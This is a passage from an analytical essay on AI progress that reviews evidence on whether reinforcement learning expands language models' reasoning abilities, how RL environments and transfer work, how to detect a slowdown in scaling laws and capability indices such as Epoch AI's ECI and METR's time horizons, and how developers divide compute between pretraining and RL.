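Lucky guessing doesn't explain much of this result, although a model with hundreds of attempts may hit on the right number by chance. Yue and colleagues removed AIME problems that the model could sometimes guess without reasoning, then read its solutions to the hardest of those left. Leaving out one ambiguous case, the base model had at least one valid solution for five of the six problems it rarely got right. Programming results followed the same pattern, and a program can hardly pass a full set of tests by luck.

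In these runs, the RL model ended with a pass@1 of 28.3%, about 41 points below the 69.1% that the base model reached with 256 attempts (pass@256). Even if the base model's pass@256 is a ceiling, something other than that ceiling must have slowed the RL model's progress. A better RL method could still bring large gains by making the model reliable on problems it can already solve occasionally.

### ProRL's reply and the experiments of 2026

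A month later, Liu, Diao and colleagues at Nvidia argued in *ProRL* (2025) that RL can reach new solutions if it runs longer and on a wider range of tasks. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model for more than 2,000 steps on 136,000 problems in mathematics, programming, science, logic puzzles and instruction following. To keep training stable, they penalised the model for drifting too far from a reference copy of itself and periodically replaced that copy with a newer one. On some tasks, the trained model succeeded where the starting model had failed in every attempt. The gains were greatest where the starting model was weak, and coverage still fell on some mathematics tests.

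In mathematics, most experiments from 2026 agree with Yue and colleagues. In *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026), Cai, Fang and colleagues trained five models with ordinary RL, and pass@256 fell by an average of 0.5 points. In *Steepest Paths First* (2026), 100 steps of RL raised pass@1 by 7.2 points, while pass@256 on the harder problems stayed within 0.4 points of the starting model's. *What Broke & Why* (2026) calls its own small test decisive because pass@64 fell from 0.667 to 0.633 after RL. But that drop could be a single problem, from 20 solved out of 30 to 19, so the test adds little evidence.

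Yang (2026), in *What Outcome RL Buys*, tested 20 published RL models, including ProRL's second version, against the reasoning models they started from. Each model made eight attempts at every problem. Yang divided the change in pass@1 into three parts:

- finishing, which is giving an answer before the token limit
- reliability, which is being right more often once finished
- reach, which is solving problems that the starting model finished eight times and got wrong every time, minus the reverse

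Reach added at most 2.1 points on each of four sets of physics and mathematics problems. Yang then checked 121 cases in which only the RL model had solved a physics problem. With 56 more attempts, the starting model solved 87 of them. In another 22, the RL model's success didn't hold up when the models tried again, and in 9 the answers differed only in form, which left 3 cases with a real difference in the physics. The number of training steps was almost unrelated to how many problems a model had newly learned to solve reliably (correlation 0.13), which counts against the idea that longer training is enough.

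The definition of reach is strict because it leaves out problems that the starting model never solved but where it ran out of tokens at least once. Counting those as unsolved raises the reach of ProRL's second version to 6.7 points. The starting model might solve some of them with a higher token limit, so the true figure for new abilities probably lies between the strict figure and 6.7.

RL has expanded coverage more clearly outside standard mathematics. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* found that RL usually raised pass@1 and lowered pass@1024 in mathematics. But on BoxNet, a task the base model rarely solved, RL on mathematics raised pass@1 from 3.8% to 9.9% and pass@1024 from 34% to 51%. In competitive programming, *Scaling Reasoning Tokens via RL and Parallel Thinking* (2026) reports that an RL model still clearly outperformed the fine-tuned model it started from, even at 256 attempts.

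The best evidence that RL can build something new comes from an artificial language, because researchers know exactly what was in the model's pretraining data. *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe, 2026) uses invented rules that expand a symbol into a short string, such as b into dff, or contract the string back into the symbol. The researchers pretrained a small model on chains of these steps, then used RL to reward it for contracting a long string to the single symbol it had come from. The harder problems used strings that take too many steps to contract within a limit of 256 tokens.

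With 1,024 attempts per problem, the pretrained model solved 17.5% of 80 test problems and none of the 32 hardest. After RL, it solved problems of the hardest kind within 16 attempts. It had learned to combine rules into shortcuts that had not appeared in pretraining. For example, it contracted bae directly to a, merging the rules that turn ae into c and bc into a.

The result carried over to Qwen3-4B, an ordinary language model, on the task of simplifying logic circuits. With 16 attempts per problem, the model trained with RL solved 27, 20, 6 and 4 of the 40 problems at each of four increasing levels of difficulty. The starting model had rarely solved such problems with 1,024 attempts. The trained model also used one shortcut that training had never required, and applied it correctly in 7 of 9 cases.

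These problems were hard because of the token limit, so the starting models might have solved some of them step by step with a higher limit. Yang would count that as finishing. The experiment therefore shows that RL can build procedures the base model didn't have, but it is weaker evidence that RL lets a model solve problems the base model couldn't solve at any length.

Abdulsalam and colleagues also varied the pretraining. When contractions appeared about as often overall but less often in sequence, RL produced hardly any shortcuts, so the base model must already have suitable behavior for RL to build on. *Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite* (2025) similarly found that RL built new combinations of skills when the model had already learned the component skills. When fine-tuning had taught the combined task directly, RL only made known solutions more frequent, and the fine-tuned model caught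 up with the RL-trained one within 32 attempts.

*On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025) offers a way to reconcile the two sides. In its controlled experiments, RL raised pass@128 only on tasks that pretraining had not covered heavily, and only if the training problems were at the edge of the model's competence. Standard mathematics does not meet the first condition because pretraining covers it heavily. Some of the narrowing may also come from the training method. In *Deep Dense Exploration for LLM Reinforcement Learning via Pivot-Driven Resampling* (2026), the base model overtook ordinary GRPO at 64 attempts on school mathematics problems, but a variant designed to explore more still led the base model at 128 attempts, by 92.9% to 91.4%.

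RL also seems to improve factual recall. *Beyond Reasoning* (2026) found that RL models answered factual questions much better than base models when given a few attempts, but that their lead narrowed as the number of attempts increased to 256. RL had apparently taught the models to retrieve facts they had already learned in pretraining.

The experiments suggest that RL mainly makes a model more reliable at what it can already do, and occasionally combines those skills into new ones. The added reliability is valuable because a user who can't check answers gets little benefit from a model that is right once in 256 attempts. If so, the returns to RL depend on the base model, and a company that stops improving pretraining should expect RL to run out of skills to make more reliable or combine.

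### How a fixed set of tasks runs out

The model learns from a problem only if some of its attempts succeed and others fail, so a fixed set of problems becomes less useful as training goes on. Suppose a developer has 10,000 problems, of which the model always solves 2,000, sometimes solves 5,000 and never solves 3,000. After some training, it always solves 4,500 of the 5,000 and sometimes solves 1,000 of the 3,000. The number of useful problems has dropped from 5,000 to 1,500. A random batch of 48 problems now contains about 7 useful ones, compared with 24 at the start.

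Filtering out useless problems saves compute but doesn't supply new ones. The developer needs harder problems with reliable answers, and as the model improves, fewer people can write or check them. Alternatively, the developer can find ways to help the model solve problems it currently can't.

Cai and colleagues did this with a few solutions from a teacher. To measure how many attempts the model needed on each problem, they ran three separate trials of up to 256 attempts. They selected 10 problems that it solved only after more than 32 attempts and 10 that it had not solved within 256. A teacher wrote solutions to these 20, and the model trained on them before ordinary RL on problems of suitable difficulty. After three such rounds, pass@256 had risen by an average of 9.8 points over the base models. The teacher supplied information the model lacked, so the method is partly distillation, which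 Yue and colleagues had also found to expand coverage. Sorting the problems also takes a lot of compute, since a problem that the model never solves takes 768 attempts to classify.

Such help doesn't always work. Yang trained an 8-billion-parameter model on physics problems it almost never solved and supplied the physical setup in five ways. None clearly improved on plain RL on new problems without the help. Two published models trained with hints had a reach of at most 1.8 points. The experiments used different subjects and measures, so they don't directly contradict each other, but they make it doubtful that hints alone can keep a set of problems useful.

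### Tasks a model can practise on

A model can easily practise on mathematics problems and programming exercises because a program can check an attempt in seconds. For work such as using a web browser, the developer also has to build an environment, the software in which the model acts. Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, wrote that it must be possible to start a new attempt, make many attempts, and reward them automatically (quoted in Willison, 2025).

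Building reinforcement learning environments has become an industry. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2025) describes a supply chain of companies that build them to teach models skills such as financial modelling in Excel, in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*. In September 2025, The Information reported that Anthropic's leaders had discussed spending more than $1 billion on environments over the following year.

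In June 2026 Patel argued in *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job* that a task for reinforcement learning must be grindable as well as checkable. A task is grindable if a developer can run many attempts in parallel in a simulator that resets and behaves the same way each time. He uses this to explain why AI had improved more slowly at operating computers than at programming. It is easy to check whether a model has ordered the right item from a shop, but a thousand agents can't practise on Amazon's real checkout page because Amazon would block them. A developer has to build a copy of the site, which at the time took a lot of human labour. Patel also mentions other causes, including a lack of good visual data in pretraining and the roughly one million tokens that an hour of video takes up.

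A calculation with invented prices shows why repetition matters. Suppose a copy of an office application costs $300,000 and supports 1,000 tasks. If the model can practise each task 25 times, with 16 attempts each time, the copy supports 400,000 attempts at 75 cents each, plus compute. A court case might also cost $300,000, but it gives the model only one attempt, and the result arrives months or years later. The developer can't rerun the case to find out which argument decided the outcome.

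Patel expects the problem with computer use to be temporary. Once models can program accurate copies of applications, they will be able to practise on them, and building the copies is good programming practice. He doesn't expect practising on copies to work for running a business, winning an election or trading profitably, where the outcome depends on other people and on conditions that keep changing. Models learn much less than people from each example, so he thinks the few attempts the real world allows won't be enough.

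Patel's proposed remedy is to let models learn from their work after release. In one method, on-policy self-distillation, a copy of the model that has seen a whole work session acts as the teacher. The developer trains the original model to make the same predictions without seeing the session. This gives a training signal for every token and needs no automatic check of the outcome, but it can pass on only what the teacher has correctly learned. In a more speculative version, which Patel calls dreaming, the model builds its own simulations of a user's work and practises in them.

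### Transfer beyond the trained tasks

Developers would need far fewer environments if practice in some areas improved performance in others. Patel says the laboratories are betting on this, and in June he considered it an open question.

Published experiments show some transfer between neighbouring subjects. All 20 models in Yang's study had trained on competition mathematics, and almost all had seen little or no physics during RL. Greater reliability added an average of 3.2 points on physics among the 16 whose starting models already finished nearly all their answers. The gain on competition mathematics was about 8 points among those whose starting models already finished at least 90% of their answers. The two groups are not identical, but the comparison suggests that a substantial part of the benefit carried over. The BoxNet gain also came from training on mathematics. However, Tan and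 colleagues saw little transfer from mathematics to code, and *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* found that transfer and forgetting varied with the test, the training data and the base model.

In an April 2026 analysis, Epoch AI looked for transfer in the progress of leading models. It found that since reasoning models arrived, progress had been faster on three measures: the ECI, METR's time horizon and an index of mathematics tests. It found no acceleration on a fourth, an index built from WeirdML, in which models write programs for unusual machine-learning problems. A single straight line fitted the WeirdML data best, meaning that models kept improving at the same rate.

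WeirdML gives a model five chances to submit working code and no outside tools. Epoch AI suggests that recent RL has not focused on such conditions. If so, the benefits of RL may be quite narrow, since WeirdML is also a programming test with checkable results. But the index covers only about a year of models from before the change, so Epoch AI had little chance of detecting a break. The three measures that did accelerate also concentrate on mathematics and programming, which companies train on directly. The comparison is therefore only weak evidence for or against wide transfer.

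The mathematical results of 2026 show how far AI can go in a subject that suits RL. Patel (2026), in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, recalls that in 2024 models could barely solve high-school competition problems. By autumn 2026, OpenAI's system had solved a Millennium Prize problem, on the equations of fluid flow, in 88 hours, and AI had produced hundreds of other important results. The solutions to open problems were not in any training text, so these systems don't just repeat what people have written. This is compatible with Yue and colleagues' findings, because a new proof can combine known steps. The progress also can't be credited to RL alone, since base models improved and developers could use far more inference compute on a single problem.

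The proofs also don't show that RL transfers to work without checkable results. Patel quotes Toby Ord's objection that there is very little evidence of AI asking powerful questions or finding profound new fields of mathematics. Patel replies that AI solved a Millennium Prize problem without those abilities.

These results were a major reason Patel changed his mind in November. Earlier in the year, he would have expected superintelligence to take at least most of a decade. He now expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and the best experts in every field by 2030. He argues that AI research suits current models even better than mathematics does, because mathematicians want to understand their subject, whereas an AI company mainly wants a recipe for training better models and can test it by experiment. Automated researchers could then find the methods that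 today's models lack.

This leaves much of his June argument intact. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026), published later in November, Patel still says that models are less productive at ordinary jobs because they lack some learning abilities. Beren Millidge, chief technology officer of the AI company Zyphra, made a related point in *AI researchers debate how close we are to recursive self-improvement* (2026), a debate that Patel hosted in September. If AI has not transformed the world by 2036, Millidge thinks the most likely technical reason is that models became extremely good at everything people put into an RL environment but never became as capable in the real world. He considers this unlikely, because RL already generalises to some extent in practice.

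Patel's new forecast depends heavily on whether AI research is as easy to practise as mathematics. A computer can check a formal proof with certainty, but a short experiment can make the worse training recipe look better. In the ScaleRL experiments, the run with long answers looked much worse than the standard run early on, although its ceiling was higher. An AI system that practised research on short versions of these runs would be rewarded for choosing the recipe with the lower ceiling.

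## How to detect a slowdown, and what can be mistaken for one

A developer can test for a slowdown by repeating training runs and changing one input at a time. Outsiders mostly have test scores and release dates, so they have to look for a change in a trend. Many things besides diminishing returns can cause such a change.

### Predicting a larger run from smaller ones

The test for whether a large run falls short of its scaling law has four steps:

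1. Fix the recipe, including the mix of training text, the tokenizer and the held-out test. Some settings, such as the learning rate, have to change with model size, so choose the rule for changing them in advance.
2. Choose one input to increase. If it is total compute, also fix the rule for dividing compute between model size and text.
3. Train several small models, and repeat some of the runs to see how much the results vary by chance.
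4. Fit a scaling law, predict a larger run's loss with a margin of error, then train the larger model and compare.

The invented model family from earlier has losses of 2.500, 2.294 and 2.131 at 1, 10 and 100 units of compute. Each tenfold increase in compute lowers the loss by 79% as much as the one before, so the next should lower it by 0.130, to 2.001.

Suppose that repeated runs differ by a standard deviation of 0.003. The calculation multiplies differences between the three small runs, so their errors grow to about 0.010 in the prediction. With the large run's own variation added, a miss has to exceed about 0.022 (two standard deviations) to be convincing. This margin is a sixth of the expected gain, so a developer with only these three runs could easily overlook a 15% shortfall. For a run at 10,000 units, the margin grows to about 0.042. More small runs would narrow it, provided the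 formula is right.

The fit also assumes that the recipe works equally well at every scale. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) discusses methods that help little or do harm in small runs and help more in large ones. In its invented example, a mixture-of-experts model is 1.1 times as efficient as an ordinary one at 10^20 FLOPs and 4 times as efficient at 10^25. If the advantage grew by the same factor with each tenfold increase in compute, the forecast would still hold. The reducible loss would follow a power law with an exponent about 11% larger than the ordinary model's, and that larger exponent would already be visible in the small runs.

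A method that helps more at some scales than at others is a bigger problem. If it starts to help only at scales beyond those of the small runs, the large run will do better than forecast. Patel and Han suspect that strict filtering of the training text may have the opposite effect, suiting small models better than large ones. The large run would then fall short of its forecast because of the filter, and the developer could find this out by repeating the run with a looser filter.

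### Why a ceiling is hard to see early

Suppose two RL recipes start from the same pass rate of 20%. After C units of compute, the first has raised the pass rate by 0.4 / (1 + 1/C) and the second by 0.8 / (1 + 2/C). As compute grows, the first recipe's gain approaches 40 percentage points and the second's approaches 80.

| Compute (C) | Gain with the first recipe | Gain with the second recipe |
|---|---|---|
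| 0.01 | 0.004 | 0.004 |
| 0.1 | 0.036 | 0.038 |
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.27 |
| 10 | 0.36 | 0.67 |
| 100 | 0.40 | 0.78 |

When C is small, both formulas give roughly 0.4 · C, where 0.4 is the ratio of the ceiling to the midpoint for both recipes. Early measurements can therefore determine this ratio but not the ceiling itself.

At C = 0.1, the recipes differ by 0.17 percentage points. With one attempt at each of 1,000 problems, a pass rate near 24% has a standard error of up to 1.3 points from chance alone. A developer would need about 240,000 problems to make the difference twice the standard error. At C = 1, the difference is 6.7 points, more than four standard errors on the same 1,000 problems. By then the first recipe has made half of its total gain. The developer has to use roughly that much compute to tell from the data which ceiling applies.

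People can also conclude too early that progress is slowing. METR had fitted S-curves to its time horizons (the length of task that a model completes half the time) and found inflection points, after which growth slows, far in the future. In February 2026, Ge, Bastani and Bastani fitted an S-curve to METR's latest data and concluded that the inflection point had already passed.

Results from the following months did not support this. In March, the leading model had a horizon of about 12 hours. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported horizons of up to 27 hours for the best public models on new, harder tasks, with horizons doubling about every 3.6 months. The tasks had changed, so the two horizons are not strictly comparable, but neither the level nor the doubling time suggests that the curve was already flattening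 in February.

### Scaling laws with breaks

A simple power law has only one slope. Caballero, Gupta, Rish and Krueger (2022), in *Broken Neural Scaling Laws*, proposed a formula whose slope can change. With one break it is

L(C) = E + b · C^(−c₀) · (1 + (C/d)^(1/f))^(−c₁ · f)

The break is at d units of compute, and f sets how gradual it is. The reducible loss falls with exponent c₀ well below d, where the last factor is close to 1, and with exponent c₀ + c₁ well above d. A negative c₁ therefore describes a slowdown, and a positive c₁ describes an acceleration. Each additional break adds another factor of the same form.

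Caballero and colleagues fitted the formula to results from image recognition, language, reinforcement learning and other areas, and it usually extrapolated better than simpler formulas. It can also describe curves that a power law can't, such as a test error that rises for a while before falling again, or an arithmetic score that stays near zero and then climbs sharply. A developer can use it to check whether a bend in the data is more than noise and to estimate where the bend begins.

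A fitted formula can't reveal a sharp break that lies beyond the data. Suppose three model families have the same losses up to 1,000 units of compute, with an irreducible loss of 1.5 and an exponent of 0.1. Beyond that point, the exponent stays at 0.1 in one family, rises to 0.15 in another and drops to 0.05 in the third. At 10,000 units, their losses are 1.898, 1.855 and 1.947. No formula fitted only to the runs up to 1,000 units could predict which family would do worst.

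The formula's flexibility is also a weakness, because each break adds three constants, which lets it fit almost any small set of runs. After a disappointing run, an analyst can always add a break just before it and report a good fit. The added break describes the slowdown but doesn't explain it, and a single point beyond the break is weak evidence of the new slope.

### Finding a trend break in published scores

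Outsiders can't repeat OpenAI's training runs, so they compare released models by date. That requires one scale for models that took different tests. In a mathematics index it built for *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?*, Epoch AI uses a formula from exam research for the probability that a model answers a question correctly:

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

θ is the model's ability, b is the question's difficulty, and a is how sharply the question separates stronger models from weaker ones. The ECI applies the same idea to whole benchmarks. Epoch AI fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. A point on the index has no meaning outside that scale, and there is no guarantee that the step from 130 to 140 is as large, in any other sense, as the step from 150 to 160.

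Epoch AI tested whether progress had changed pace by fitting eight curves to the ECI and three other measures. It fitted each curve to the early data, predicted later scores, then added one observation and repeated. It judged the curves mainly by their prediction errors over the following six months, then checked whether leaving out a single AI model would change the ranking. It also prepared the data in four ways, partly because a company that releases models more often can appear to be progressing faster.

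This is much better than drawing a line through all the points and looking for a bend, because a flexible curve that fits the noise will predict badly. But Epoch AI was looking for acceleration. Its eight curves are a straight line, two combinations of straight lines, and five smooth curves that can only stay straight or steepen. A search for a slowdown should also include curves that flatten, such as a sigmoid.

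The clearest break in the ECI came in 2024. Epoch AI finds that the frontier (the best score so far) has advanced by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared that September, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning. Ivanov cites 16.6 points a year for Epoch AI's frontier trend, so the pace depends on the version of the estimate.

Progress also seems to have sped up among models without reasoning. Epoch AI's scores for the best of them rose by only 1.4 points in the 13 months from GPT-4 to the April 2024 version of GPT-4 Turbo, and then by 10 points to GPT-4.5, less than 11 months later. The 1.4-point rise is uncertain, because the 90% interval for GPT-4 runs from 121 to 130. Even so, the pattern suggests that something besides reasoning also changed in 2024.

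A slowdown would take months to show up in the index. If the pace dropped from 14 points a year to 7, the frontier would take about five months to fall 3 points below its old trend, and the 90% interval for a new leading model is about 3 points in each direction. After Claude Fable 5 set a record of 162.5 on 9 June 2026, almost eight weeks passed without a better score. The frontier would have risen by only 2 points in that time at the usual pace, so the gap is not evidence of a slowdown.

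### When the test runs out of room

Benchmark saturation makes steady progress look like a slowdown. In Epoch AI's formula, with the parameter a set to 1, a model whose ability equals a question's difficulty has a 50% chance of answering correctly. If its ability then rises by one unit a year, that chance rises to 73%, 88%, 95%, 98% and 99% over five years. The yearly gain shrinks from 23 points to about 1, even though ability rises at a constant rate. An index can correct for this only while some of its benchmarks are still hard enough to separate the best models.

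Saturation can also make results erratic instead of flat. In March 2026, METR's test set had about 230 tasks, none longer than 30 hours. METR (2026) examined how much the estimated time horizon of Claude Opus 4.6, then the leading model, depended on choices in the analysis. Leaving out the tasks that METR had made public cut the estimate from 12 hours to just over 7, almost entirely because of four research-engineering tasks on which the model did much better than its predecessor.

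Better performance on short tasks could lower a model's estimated time horizon. METR fits a logistic curve to the success rate at each task length, and occasional failures on very short tasks make that curve shallower, so it extends further into longer tasks. If Opus 4.6 had succeeded at every task under 15 minutes, its estimated horizon would have dropped from 12 hours to 9.

The recorded task lengths are uncertain too. METR estimates that 80% of individual human attempts take between a third and three times a task's true length. Correcting for such errors might reduce the leading models' horizons by about 30%, but the reduction could be anywhere from zero to 60%.

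These errors matter less for a trend than for a single model. If the doubling time is 3.6 months, a factor-of-two error in a model's time horizon moves the model only 3.6 months along the trend. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, carried the uncertainty in human times through the whole calculation. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error in human times could change the horizons by a factor of 2.3.

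ErnestScribbler could not test one bias that might affect the slope. If METR gave harder tasks to more skilled people, they would finish those tasks faster than the people who did the easier tasks would have. METR would then underestimate the horizons of the newest models most, and progress would appear slower than it was.

### Other false signs

A pause in spending flattens a curve plotted against time. With the Chinchilla ratio of 0.70, a company that quadruples its compute each year removes 19% of the reducible loss each year. If it only doubles its compute, it removes 10%. An outsider would see progress fall by almost half, even though the return on each tenfold increase in compute stayed the same.

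Releases of cheaper models can also be mistaken for a slowdown. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Instant, released in May 2026, scored 143.6 on Epoch AI's index, below the 147.1 of o3, which was more than a year older. But the full GPT-5.5 had scored 158.7 in April. A trend based on one product line, or on an average of all releases, partly measures how a company divides its range between strong models and cheap ones. Tracking only the frontier avoids this problem as long as companies release their best models. If they keep more of those models internal, a public index will fall behind what training can achieve.

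Changing the test set can create an apparent slowdown or hide a real one. Anthropic's in-house version of the ECI is a different index from Epoch AI's, though news reports often treat them as the same. GPT-4o, o1 and o3 score 127, 142.5 and 149 on Anthropic's version, and 128.8, 142.7 and 147.1 on Epoch AI's. The step from o1 to o3 is therefore 6.5 points on Anthropic's index and 4.4 on Epoch AI's. An analyst who switched from Anthropic's index to Epoch AI's in the middle of a series could miss about 2 points of progress, more than the frontier gains in a month. To link two tests safely, an analyst has to run the same older models on both.

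Gains from a new training method can hide diminishing returns from an old one. Suppose pretraining adds 10 points to an index in one year, 5 in the next and 2 in the third, while RL adds nothing, then 5, then 8. The index rises by 10 points every year, although pretraining adds only a fifth as much in the third year as in the first. Ge and colleagues tried to separate such effects by splitting capability into a base part and a reasoning part, each with its own rate of improvement. Finished models' scores contain too little information to separate the two parts reliably. A developer can measure them directly by testing the base model before RL and comparing finished models at the same inference compute.

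### Why loss and capability disagreed in 2026

The same problem came up in late 2026, when measures of progress gave conflicting results. In Cotra and Denain's fit, OpenAI's loss has fallen about seven times faster since February 2026 than before. But Techkoll reports that METR finds no break at that time in the ECI or in its own METR Capability Index (MCI).

Epoch AI's scores confirm this for the first months. The highest score by any model rose at 14.7 points a year from GPT-5 in August 2025 to GPT-5.2 Pro in December, and at 15.0 points a year from then until Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. The highest score by an OpenAI model rose by 8.0 points in the eight months before GPT-5.2 Pro and by 6.6 in the seven months after it. These figures don't include GPT-6 or later models, which account for most of the fall in loss. GPT-5.5 still had about the same loss as GPT-4.5, according to Don't Worry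 About the Vase.

Rescaling one of the measures can't remove the conflict. Suppose capability were a smooth function of loss alone, even a curved one. When the loss began to fall seven times faster, the capability score would also have begun to rise seven times faster, because the function's slope is the same just before and just after the break. If the score kept rising at the same rate, either it depends on something besides loss or one of the measurements is wrong.

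RL had already shown that a model's score can rise with little change in loss, since o3 scores 22 points more than GPT-4o on Anthropic's index at almost the same loss. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) reports that Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140. GPT-5.5 scores 21 points more than GPT-4.5 on Epoch AI's index at a similar loss.

Kaplan concludes from such cases that loss doesn't measure much of what makes models capable. A model with lower loss can even score lower on capability, as GPT-4.5 does when compared with o3, by 12 points on Anthropic's index. Kaplan was responding to Pachocki's proposal that companies agree on common limits, set partly by loss, and not cross them until they can understand and monitor their models well enough. *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (凤凰网, 2026) points out that such a limit would have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable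 o3.

Kaplan also objects that a company could easily make its loss worse without weakening the finished model. Companies have little reason to do this now, but they would have one if they committed to limits on loss. A loss that stopped falling would then be weaker evidence that pretraining had slowed. Kaplan wants companies to track loss together with the overall capability of finished models, the models' ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research.

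In a note of 5 December 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and Brian Goodrich of METR offered an explanation for the missing break, which Techkoll summarises as follows. Models differ in how well they use additional output tokens, and getting better at this can raise benchmark scores even when the base model's loss hardly changes. The balance between this kind of progress and improvement in the base model has varied over time at OpenAI. Both count towards ECI and MCI scores because the two measures let models use output tokens flexibly.

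Suppose, to use invented numbers, that better base models added 2 points to the index in 2025 and better use of tokens added 12, and that in 2026 each added 7. The index would rise by 14 points in both years, even though the loss would show a sharp break.

The explanation is tentative. METR's *Notes* page describes its contents as "Rough/unpolished research updates and speculation". It also requires progress in using tokens to have slowed by about as much as pretraining sped up, which would be a coincidence. There is some independent reason to expect the slowdown in using tokens. Ord and Epoch AI both forecast in 2025 that RL compute could not keep growing tenfold every few months, and models learn to use long reasoning through RL. If METR is right, the steady ECI of 2026 could mask a slowdown in RL that better base models made up for.

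Scoring the same models with a small, fixed number of output tokens would test METR's explanation. If it is right, those scores should start improving faster in 2026, as OpenAI's loss does, and should have risen much less in 2024 and 2025 than the scores with unlimited tokens. If they don't speed up in 2026 either, the fall in loss probably reflects something that matters little for the benchmarks, such as a better fit to OpenAI's own code.

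### Trend breaks at single companies

The ECI frontier follows whichever company is ahead, so its trend can break when only one company's pace changes. nostalgebraist argues that OpenAI and Anthropic each doubled their pace once, and attributes the frontier's 2024 break to OpenAI's speed-up. That speed-up let OpenAI overtake the other companies, after which its trend almost matched the frontier's. Anthropic has taken over the frontier since its own speed-up in late 2025.

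Epoch AI's scores support most of this.

| Company | Period | Points a year |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-4 (March 2023) to GPT-4o (May 2024) | 2.2 |
| OpenAI | o1-mini (September 2024) to GPT-5.5 Pro (April 2026) | 15.6 |
| Anthropic | Claude 2 (July 2023) to Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) | 11.1 |
| Anthropic | Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude Sonnet 4.5 (September 2025) | 13.3 |
| Anthropic | Claude Sonnet 4.5 to Claude Fable 5 (June 2026) | 22.4 |

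The first row starts just after the jump to GPT-4, so it understates OpenAI's earlier pace and makes its acceleration look larger than twofold. Anthropic's pace barely changed in 2024, as nostalgebraist says, but its later acceleration depends heavily on the last model, Claude Fable 5. If the final period ends instead with Claude Opus 4.8, released 12 days earlier, the pace is only 16.4 points a year.

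An acceleration can be a one-time jump, a steeper slope, or both. In its assessment of Anthropic's 1.9-fold acceleration, METR argued that a jump didn't explain all of it. In *dprkay's Shortform*, dprkay (2026) redrew METR's graph with other trend lines. A jump when Anthropic introduced its larger Mythos models, followed by a slope 1.63 times as steep as before, also fit the points quite well. There are too few models to tell how much of the gain came from the jump.

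The cause of Anthropic's faster pace affects what a later slowdown would mean. If part of the gain came from a single step to larger models, Anthropic's scores will fall behind the steeper line once that step is over. Someone who had extended that line would report a slowdown, even though Anthropic's underlying rate of progress had not changed. If nostalgebraist is right that Anthropic benefited from large-scale RL later than OpenAI, the fast pace will also end, once RL compute can no longer grow quickly. If AI assistance with research is the main cause, as METR thinks likely, the pace could hold or increase.

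### What the signs can show

| Sign | What it shows | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|
| A large run misses its forecast by more than the noise | This recipe yields less than its small runs predicted | Whether a bug, the data or the whole paradigm is the cause |
| A fitted RL curve levels off, with data well past its midpoint | The run is close to the ceiling of its recipe | Where another recipe would level off |
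| Scores on one benchmark stop rising near the maximum | The test has little room left | Whether the models have stopped improving |
| Loss stays flat from year to year | Base models are not getting better at predicting the test text | Whether compute stopped growing or stopped helping, or how RL is doing |
| A capability index stays on its line | Total progress on its benchmarks is steady | Which kind of training produces it, or whether one of them is fading |
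| A capability index falls below its line for half a year or more | Released models are improving more slowly on its benchmarks | Whether returns, spending or release policy changed |

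## When it pays to move compute to another paradigm

A developer can have good reason to move compute out of a paradigm that shows no sign of slowing down. The decision depends on whether the next unit of compute would add more there or elsewhere.

Suppose that a model's score is

S = log₁₀(P) + log₁₀(R)

Suppose a model's score is log₁₀(P) + log₁₀(R), where P is the compute spent on pretraining and R is the compute spent on RL, in the same units. The score then rises in a straight line against the log of either one. With 100 units of pretraining and 1 of RL, the score is 2. Ten more units of pretraining would raise it by log₁₀(110/100), or about 0.04. Ten more units of RL would raise it by log₁₀(11/1), or about 1.04, which is about 25 times as much.

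| Pretraining | RL | Gain from 10 more units of pretraining | Gain from 10 more units of RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 0.04 | 1.04 |
| 100 | 10 | 0.04 | 0.30 |
| 100 | 30 | 0.04 | 0.12 |
| 100 | 100 | 0.04 | 0.04 |

Until RL also has 100 units, every additional unit should go to RL. After that, RL no longer has an advantage, and the developer does best to divide further compute equally. The base models don't improve while all new compute goes to RL, so someone who watched only them might conclude that pretraining had stopped working, although ten more units of pretraining would have added 0.04 at any point in that period.

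The two slopes may differ. Suppose a tenfold increase in compute adds *a* points in pretraining and *b* points in RL. If *P* and *R* are the compute spent on each, the next unit adds an amount proportional to *a*/*P* in pretraining and *b*/*R* in RL. These gains are equal when *P*/*R* = *a*/*b*. Ord's figures imply that a tenfold increase in RL is worth a third as much as one in pretraining, in which case RL should get a quarter of the compute.

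### Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5

GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, was the first GPT model to use less training compute than its predecessor. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) attributes this mainly to the higher returns on additional compute in post-training. Most earlier language models had used about 100 times as much compute for pretraining as for post-training, as in the first row of the table. With the techniques behind reasoning models, tripling post-training compute became at least as useful as tripling pretraining compute. At the old proportions, tripling post-training compute adds 2% to total training compute, while tripling pretraining compute almost triples the total.

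Epoch AI estimates very roughly that new post-training techniques let a developer cut pretraining compute tenfold and still get the same performance. In its illustration, $20 million of pretraining and $2 million of new post-training match the performance of $200 million of pretraining and $2 million of older post-training. Post-training spending is the same in both cases, so the saving comes from the better method. Moving money into that method would bring a further gain.

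By one estimate from late 2025, a unit of compute was about 30 times as useful in post-training as in pretraining. The formula above gives a similar advantage of 100/3, or about 33, if pretraining uses 100 times as much compute as RL and RL has the slope Ord found. That advantage does not last long if RL compute grows tenfold every four months, because at that rate RL compute grows 33-fold in about six months.

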